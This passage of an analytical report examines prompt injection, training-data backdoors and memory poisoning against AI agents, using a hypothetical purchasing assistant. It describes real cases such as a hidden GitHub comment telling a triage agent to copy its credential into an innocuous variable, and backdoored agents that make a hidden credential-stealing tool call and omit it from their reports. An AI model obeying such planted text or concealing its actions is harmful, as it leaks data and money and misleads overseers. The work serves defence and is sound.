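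Whether to act on a sentence depends on facts that aren't in it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains this with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which an information flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what conditions it passes. A notice of changed bank details may be fine from the supplier's finance office after a confirming phone call, but an identically worded notice from anyone else may be fraudulent. This argument is better than the one about grammar because it would apply even to a model that understood English perfectly. It also applies to human clerks, who pay false invoices too. Firms deal with that by having someone check the details through another channel, rather than expecting the clerk to spot every forgery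 by reading closely.

As for training, Ye and colleagues found that rewording an attack while keeping its argument intact cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. A model that judged text by its source would have treated both versions alike. Pant and colleagues add that a finite training set can't guarantee a model's behaviour on the unlimited number of ways to encode the same request. Narisetty and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, which show attack success in coding environments rising from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some targets must have been much harder to break than others.

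Nobody can calculate the odds that a prompt injection will succeed against a language model. Testers can only report how often the attacks they tried got through. Other security is probabilistic too, since an attacker might guess a password, but an engineer can calculate the odds of guessing a random key and lengthen the key until they are negligible.

The argument gives good reason to think that an ordinary language model can't guarantee resistance to injection by itself, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is unsolvable or establish how low the success rate can go. David C is similarly careful, writing that injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Google gives similar advice to users of its office software in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, where Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not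 a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### Routes into a software pipeline

Hostile text must reach the model's context window to have any effect. The routes into the window differ mainly in who can write to them and whether a person is likely to see the text.

Almost anyone can publish a web page, and the instructions injected into it need not be visible. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70% of the injected instructions in its sample were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP response headers. In the paper's tests, models followed injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Converting a page to plain text removes information about which words belong to the article and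 which to a hidden comment.

Email takes even less effort, since the attacker only needs an address. The message can then sit in a mailbox until a search brings it into the model's context, perhaps weeks later. Brodt and colleagues describe the Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024. It made email assistants copy its hostile text into their outgoing messages, so each infected assistant could infect others. Calendar invitations can also carry hostile text. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers used one to make Google Assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom.

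Documents include invoices, CVs and text typed into web forms. Researchers attacked Salesforce's Agentforce through a form for new sales enquiries. The agent's designers had allowed it to send data only to approved domains, but the list was out of date. One domain on it had expired and could be bought for five dollars. Instructions can also be part of an image, as a demonstration against GPT-4V showed in October 2023. The purchasing assistant would receive such images as scanned invoices, and a filter that searches only a PDF's text layer would miss the instructions.

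Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software, but the host puts them in the prompt so that the model can choose a tool. In tool poisoning, the operator of a tool server writes instructions into a description, and the model may follow them without calling that tool. The operator can also supply a harmless description at first and change it after the company has approved the server. Brodt and colleagues list an attack from April 2025 in which a malicious MCP server obtained users' conversations. MCP is meant to keep the full conversation with the host, where servers can't read it, but a model can still send the text to a server in a tool call.

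A tool server can also return hostile text while working as intended. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration in which an agent used GitHub's MCP server to fetch a public bug report. The report contained an injection, and the agent leaked the contents of private repositories. Vetting tool servers defends against poisoned descriptions but not against injections in the content that servers retrieve.

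Code repositories combine easy access for outsiders with powerful agents. On GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or request, and contributors write their own descriptions of the changes they propose. The project's agents read this material to sort reports, find duplicates or review code. Some run inside the automated build system, where they may have a command shell and the project's credentials. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that receives the raw text reads them, so it can act on text the maintainer doesn't see. Text also passes in the other direction, when visitors' agents read README files written by the maintainers.

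### EchoLeak and a hidden comment on GitHub

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email, that became public in June 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email containing an injection. When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mail and files for relevant material and can place that email in the same context as confidential documents. According to Brodt and colleagues' summary, data could then leave the company without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, but the listing is not evidence that anybody has stolen data this way.

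The cause was a combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the system reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate externally. The purchasing assistant's coordinating agent would have all three if it read summaries of invoices, knew every supplier's prices and exchanged messages with the supplier's agent. The threat model prevents this by requiring that the coordinating agent have no access to other suppliers' data.

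The coding case is more recent and involved an actual attempt to attack a live project. In July 2026 a stranger opened an issue on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. To maintainers it looked like an ordinary bug report about special characters in API keys, but Nakibly and Babo found a hidden comment in the raw text, addressed to the agent that checks new issues for duplicates. In it, the stranger claimed that the agent was in a maintenance mode and told it to copy the workflow's GitHub credential into a variable with a harmless-looking name. If the agent complied, any later step that printed the variable would leak the credential in a form that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets would miss.

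The attacker had evidently studied the project, because the comment named the agent's real shell tool. The design flaw was giving both a shell and a credential to an agent that reads strangers' bug reports, when finding duplicates should need neither. The census that turned up this issue found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests. Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19%. After the researchers stripped HTML comments from the text, which deleted the hidden instructions, no model carried out any of the attacks. This precaution is easy to take, but it would not stop an instruction in plain view.

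### Thirty-six incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They sorted what happened in each into seven stages, borrowed from the analysis of conventional malware:

- initial access, when the injected text enters the context
- privilege escalation, when it overcomes the model's refusals
- reconnaissance, when it probes what the application can reach
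- persistence, when it survives in a document store or saved memory
- command and control, when the attacker can send new instructions later
- lateral movement, when it spreads to other agents, users or applications
- the final action, such as theft of data

None of the three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages. Seven of the twelve from 2024 reached at least four, and so did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case reached more than five. Coding assistants account for seven of those 21 cases, which Brodt and colleagues attribute to the assistants' ability to run code and their access to credentials.

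The stages are a good guide to where a defender could interrupt an attack, but a weaker one to what criminals are doing. Most of the 36 attacks are researchers' demonstrations against real products, and researchers get more attention for an attack that goes further than the last one. The demonstrations show that elaborate attacks are possible, but the trend towards more elaborate attacks could have appeared even if no criminals had copied them.

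In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues describe this as the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. The case shows that persuasion can get an agent to transfer real money, but it was not a theft from an unsuspecting company, because Freysa was a public contest whose organisers had invited people to try this.

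### What scans of the web and GitHub have found

Khodayari and colleagues processed 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Keyword searches produced 27,860 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly ten per million URLs. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators had put in about 81% of the injections, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. When the researchers added results from two other search services, the most widespread template only asked the model for random numbers.

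In April 2026, Google reported on its scan of the same archive, which holds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Much of what it found was educational material about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, and one site that tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, though Google thought the deletion example it looked at was unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

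*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns with clearer criminal intent, which the security company Zscaler found in July 2026. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and instructed coding agents to pay $3 to a cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and the agent made the fraudulent payment with four of them.

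Two models also accepted the fake DeBank as genuine when they had no trusted reference to the real one, but no model did when given the real site for comparison. That is encouraging for the purchasing assistant, because its threat model already includes a check in which code compares each account with the supplier record.

Nakibly and Babo's census, from November 2026, is the newest and in some ways the most informative. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text of any wording, used language models to sort it, and then reviewed every remaining item by hand. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, of which 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. More than half of the attacks targeted the maintainers' own agents. They found another four in the READMEs of two million popular repositories.

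Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects left for their own agents, recording who had claimed a task or what should happen next. The practice grew fivefold in four months, and it creates a weakness because anyone who can comment can forge such a note. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes recording an approval or a bypassed check. If an agent accepts such notes at face value, an attacker could get past a check by writing "approved" in the expected format, without having to override the agent's instructions.

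### What a count of injections can show about harm

A planted instruction causes a loss only if an agent reads the text, its model follows the instruction, the surrounding software allows the action, and the action harms somebody. The scans count planted instructions. The replays and Zscaler's tests estimate how often a model follows them in the researchers' own set-ups. None of this work measures how many deployed agents read the text or what anyone lost. The number of hostile pages doesn't show the size of the loss, since one successful invoice costs the company 4,200 pounds and a thousand pages cost it nothing if no agent with a bank account visits them.

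Counts of prompt injections can be too high. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub data by keyword, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, mostly ordinary English and people discussing prompt injection. Even a correct match may be harmless, because the same sentence can be a project's own configuration or an outsider's attack, depending on who wrote it.

Public scans can also miss the attacks that matter most. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login and most social media. The GitHub census covered only hidden text, so it would have missed visible instructions. No public scan covers email, private documents or invoices, where an attacker trying to steal money through a purchasing assistant would start.

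The rate of hidden AI-directed text in new GitHub issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million over four months in 2026. Notes that projects leave for their own agents were the largest and fastest-growing part of this text, so the increase does not by itself show a similar rise in attacks.

The scans show that people outside laboratories are attempting prompt injection, that most of their attempts are crude, and that a few attackers study a particular agent before they write to it. A company can't use the scans to estimate how many hostile invoices to expect, and would learn more from its own records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything a model reads and writes, along with its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls may be the earliest sign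 that someone is working on one.

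## Poisoned training data, documents and memory

An injected instruction stops working once its text leaves the model's context. An attacker who wants a longer-lasting effect can plant material that the system keeps, either in the model's parameters or in files its agents will read again.

Data poisoning may make the trained model misbehave in a general way, for instance by favouring one brand over another. It may also create a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A test that doesn't include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

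Some backdoors involve no outsider, because a developer can train one into its own model on purpose and then publish it.

### Who can reach which stage

| Where the material goes | What the attacker plants | Access needed | Where the effect is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Public text | A way to publish text that a crawler will collect | Model parameters |
| Fine-tuning data | Example requests and answers | A job writing examples, or a way into the dataset | Model parameters |
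| Preference data | Ratings of which answer is better | A job rating answers, or a way into the dataset | Model parameters |
| A published model | Any training data at all | Control of the training run | Model parameters |
| Document store | A false or hostile document | A way to get a document filed | The store |
| Saved memory | A false note | A way to get text in front of an agent that takes notes | The agent's notes |

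Almost anyone can attempt the attack in the first row, but with little control over the outcome. A person who posts text on the web doesn't know which developers will collect it, what their filters will remove, or how later training will change the model. Someone working on fine-tuning data is much closer to the finished model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there is less research on how practical this is. They also cite earlier attacks on these later stages of training. In one, about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Others corrupted the ratings from which a model learns people's preferences.

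### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply proportionally more poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every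 model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the corpus, that is

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked equally well. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, that would have taken about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one.

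Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. It probably also helps the attacker that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

The same pattern held when the researchers resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success rate.

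Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers continued for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw model into an assistant.

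The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to make an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. Over 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

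A large clean dataset did not keep the backdoor out, and a higher proportion of clean examples helped to hide it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the extra call on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

In the main test, the finished agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and mentioned it in none of their replies. The attacker is the model's publisher, who controls all of its training, so the experiment doesn't show what an outsider could do. It does show that an agent's account of its own work is poor evidence of what it did, since a payment agent with such a backdoor could make two transfers and report only one.

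### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data and then did everything else a developer would do. They also planted a behaviour more dangerous than gibberish. When the trigger appeared, an agent working at a computer's command line would issue a command to download and run the attacker's program.

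The researchers trained Qwen3-style models from scratch at three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all without poisoned data. One type of trigger was an unusual string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that a victim's requests might already contain. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests, ran each request 32 times, and counted the attack as successful on a request if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

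| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Unusual-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, using the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. With the other, the best result after all the training was 3.2%. Success rates also varied a lot between runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rate with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

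Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense if an agent encounters the trigger often, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary-text trigger and 1.8% of the time with the unusual string. If each try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 would have succeeded on about 44% of requests. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests or in certain training runs.

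Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests. They issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on copies of the test requests with the trigger removed.

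Post-training did not remove the backdoor either. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Before fine-tuning it was only 30.2%, because the raw model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. A developer who checked for the backdoor only before fine-tuning could have badly underestimated it.

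The attack's weak point is the number of poisoned documents it needs. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 250, which had been enough for Souly's gibberish attack, the attack failed at every model size. With 2,500 documents, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests. With 50,000 and the unusual-string trigger, it succeeded on 20.8% of requests to a model of 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.8% to one of 4 billion. These last two results each come from a single run, and the two corpora differed in size, so they do not reliably show a trend.

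This leaves open whether the near-constant count applies to actions that agents learn in pretraining. In the main experiment every model read the same corpus, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents were the same at every model size. The results therefore show that larger models were more vulnerable to an equal dose, but not how the dose needed grows with the corpus.

### Getting text into a training corpus

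In all these experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider would have to get it there first, and for a long time researchers who studied poisoning mostly assumed an outsider could do this.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to poison training data. One exploits the way many image datasets were distributed, as lists of web addresses from which each user downloaded the images later. If a domain had lapsed since the list was made, anyone could buy it and serve different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The researchers bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and over six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

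The other way was through Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its text for bulk download. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a volunteer reverts the page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring the limits and bans Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already exploited lapsed domains and found none. After they warned the maintainers, those of six datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether an image has changed. Specific vulnerabilities like these can be fixed, but the open web is harder to protect because a crawl has no trusted original to compare against.

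Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on an ordinary web page would end up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. When they substituted their own text for existing comments in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text. An openly published set of filters then let through 5.5% of the pages. Multiplied together,

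0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To land 250 poisoned pages, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would turn out to have no comment section. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated posting. At the same rate, the 500,000 documents in Hu's main experiment would take about 385 million attempts.

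Even the lower figure may be optimistic for the attacker. Graf's planted comments averaged 37.5 words and were on other people's pages, whereas Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly poison. It isn't clear that 250 pages with planted comments would be as effective as 250 of Souly's documents. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on live sites, where moderators or login requirements would stop some comments, and commercial developers may filter differently.

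Text in automated advertisements almost never reaches a training corpus, because crawlers leave it out of the plain text they extract. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf's tests, this step removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. An outsider can probably get some text into a large corpus, but has little control over how much arrives or how it is altered.

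### What small models imply about large ones

Frontier developers train on far more text than any of these researchers could afford. The estimate that NIST cites, 11 trillion tokens, is about 42 times the size of Souly's largest corpus. At that estimated size, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the tokens.

There are decent reasons to expect large models to be vulnerable. In Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed flat while the corpora grew more than twentyfold. In Hu's, the attack success rate rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. A bigger corpus also includes more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe at production scale, though they say confirming this would take a larger training budget than theirs.

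In Graf's own training runs, clean training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models, whereas in Hu's experiment it removed almost none. Graf's models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and 0.1% of their training tokens were planted text favouring one company over a rival. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted the models' preferences by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

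The two results may be compatible. Fine-tuning on conversations trains a model to answer ordinary questions, which could remove a general preference for one car maker. The conversations don't include a trigger that only the attacker knows, so fine-tuning may leave the model's response to it intact. That would make backdoors more durable than general biases. But the two teams also used different data, measures and model sizes, and nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison with the same training.

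*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that Souly's result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but notes that it doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Hu's failure with 250 documents supports that caution. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that a huge corpus protects a model by diluting the poison, but not to estimate what it would take to plant a backdoor in a frontier agent.

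The company with the purchasing assistant can't settle this, because it did not choose the training data and can't read it. If one of its models had a backdoor, an invoice could trigger it without containing any instruction, so a filter for injected instructions would have nothing to detect.

### Documents that act like injections and last like poison

Suppose a thief posing as a supplier sends a notice of changed bank details, and a clerk files it in the company's document store. A month later, an agent searches the store for that supplier, finds the notice and passes on the new account number. Is this prompt injection or poisoning?

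The notice works like an injection. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and has an effect only because the application put it in the context window. But like poisoned training data, it can mislead the model on every later request that retrieves it, no matter who makes the request, and the thief need not be around when that happens. Security researchers call this retrieval poisoning, or memory poisoning when the material is in an agent's saved notes.

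The mechanism matters most for cleanup, because staff who find the false notice can delete it, but removing a backdoor may mean retraining the model. Persistence matters for prevention, since checking the clerk's request on the day of the payment would reveal nothing wrong. The notice needs no hidden instruction, only false information, like an invoice with a false account number in the usual box.

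A planted document works only if the search retrieves it and the model then relies on it. The PoisonedRAG attack met both conditions with five planted documents per target question, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts its success rate above 90%. However, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) mentions a reproduction in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

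So dilution helps here, though it did not in training, because a search returns only a few passages and a planted one has to compete with genuine ones for a place. But a large store may not protect the company much, because a false notice about one supplier competes mainly with that supplier's own records, and there may be only a handful of those.

Models also differ in how often poisoned search results mislead them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that once the poisoned documents had reached the model, attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-5.3 and 93.3% against Llama 4. Both rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests few trials, so the gap is more believable than the exact figures.

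### False memories

An agent's saved notes are in one way easier for an attacker to poison than a document store, because the agent writes them itself. The attacker only has to get the agent to read something that leads it to save the wrong information.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested documents designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. They measured separately whether the assistant stored the memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%.

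Later requests on a related subject retrieved the tool-related memories at least 94% of the time, and the agents then acted on them 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related agent tasks and on no more than 5% of unrelated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model because it stored few of the false memories, but when a related request retrieved one, the model still acted on it 60% of the time. A stored false memory looks like background knowledge about the user, and nothing marks it as having come from a stranger's document.

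The researchers also took a sample of attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would occur, because the sample excluded attacks that had failed.

What happens next depends on the software that manages the memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the purchasing assistant, in which an email misrepresents a user's preference and asks for outgoing invoices to be sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that follows the email's request leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and forward every invoice from then on.

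Researchers planted a hostile passage in a single tool result, had the agent continue with a series of ordinary tasks, and compared five open-source memory systems using the same model. The attack succeeded in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. After the researchers refined the hostile text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. Four of the five systems stored some version of the passage almost every time, but one of those four retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returned extracted facts and left out much of the original record.

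The passage could also spread, because an agent that acted on it sometimes recorded what it had done in a new note that included the instruction. Of the later tasks in which the original, unrefined passage resurfaced, 18% to 40% involved at least one such copy. Staff who deleted only the first false note could leave others behind.

An agent with a long history was harder to mislead. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations, the share of runs affected ranged from 0% to 45%. The system that had shown the highest rate of affected tasks with the refined text dropped to zero. This fits a criticism in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) that tests of an earlier attack largely used idealised settings. The designers of that attack had reported storing their text more than 95% of the time. A figure from an empty memory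 probably overstates the danger to an assistant that has been in use for a year, but may be about right for a newly installed one.

As with backdoors, good results on ordinary performance tests don't show that an agent is safe from poisoned memory. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) answered at least 91% of questions correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories shifted their responses towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Material from another agent or a tool did more damage than material the user typed. This suggests a greater risk for the purchasing assistant, whose notes come mostly from suppliers' documents and other agents' summaries.

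*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also finds that saving notes freely and retrieving them often makes an agent better at long jobs, but both practices give an attacker more openings. The company could have its agents keep fewer notes and accept that they will ask suppliers the same questions again. Or it could let them keep the notes and make sure that no payment depends on one, which its threat model already requires.

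## Training and filtering against prompt injection

A company that wants its reading agent to ignore commands hidden in invoices can choose a model trained to do so. It can also mark the invoice as untrusted text, or have a second model screen it first. All these defences rely on a model's judgement of text that an attacker may have written. They reduce the number of successful injections, but estimates of the share that still succeed range from about 1% to over 95%, sometimes for the same defence.

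### How the defences work

The "instruction hierarchy" is the ranking of roles that models learn in training, from system messages down to tool results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI now teaches it. During training, a model works on an ordinary task while lower-ranked text, such as a search result, contains an instruction to do something else. The model earns a reward for ignoring that instruction and finishing the task, because it could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to work. OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside several defending models, so that each side faced stronger opposition as the other improved. It then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

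Other researchers have fine-tuned models on a narrower rule, which is to ignore commands inside data. StruQ separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and trains the model to obey only the instruction. MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore an embedded command over answers that follow it.

A company that can't retrain its model can still change the prompt, and two ways of doing so cost almost nothing. Spotlighting alters or delimits untrusted text to make its origin obvious to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has stopped following that request.

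A classifier is a separate, often much smaller model that labels each incoming text as clean or hostile so that the application can block hostile text. Some detectors use a hidden test instead. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the text rather than the user's request.

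In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that defences should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether a text resembles known injections, as these methods do. An attacker can keep rewording an injection but can't change what the user asked for. The paper's method, RETA, trains a model to reason about whether each action fits the request before taking it. Against two models trained this way, six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time.

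That is a good result, but I expect less from it in the purchasing assistant. The clerk asked the assistant to pay an invoice, so sending 4,200 pounds to the account printed on a hostile invoice looks like carrying out the clerk's request.

### Why static and adaptive tests disagree

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries an injection, sees how the defended system responds, and revises the injection.

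Static tests overstate how well a defence works, partly because they use old attacks. People wrote those attacks to beat earlier models, and developers may since have trained on them or similar ones. A near-zero attack success rate can then mean only that the defence recognises those particular texts. A real attacker tries other attacks when one fails.

A static test also usually gives each attack one try, whereas an adaptive test usually counts a scenario as broken if any of dozens or hundreds of tries succeeds. So some of the increase in attack success under adaptive testing comes from having more tries, and some from learning from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues separated these effects by giving an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent tries or as successive revisions. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

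The choice of test cases can also exaggerate the gap between static and adaptive results. He and colleagues tested a range of defences on a model with 4 billion parameters. The most successful attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. But the static tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive tests covered only a subset of 40 vulnerable ones to save computing time, so some of the 20-point difference may come from that selection.

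### Twelve defences in October 2025

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ten of the twelve target prompt injection:

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
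| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Fine-tuning | StruQ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Every attack got past the detector |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

For comparison, static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

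More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69%, and the human entrants collectively succeeded in all.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break each defence and did not try to measure how difficult that was, so they allowed the attacker a large computing budget. Against the classifiers, the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, which a thief emailing an invoice could not. An attack success rate of 95% under these conditions does not mean that 95% of hostile invoices would get through. The benchmarks also differed from one defence to another, so the table is a poor guide to which defence is best.

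The results show that a near-zero score against static attacks is not evidence of how a defence will perform against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are useful as one layer of a defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### A public competition

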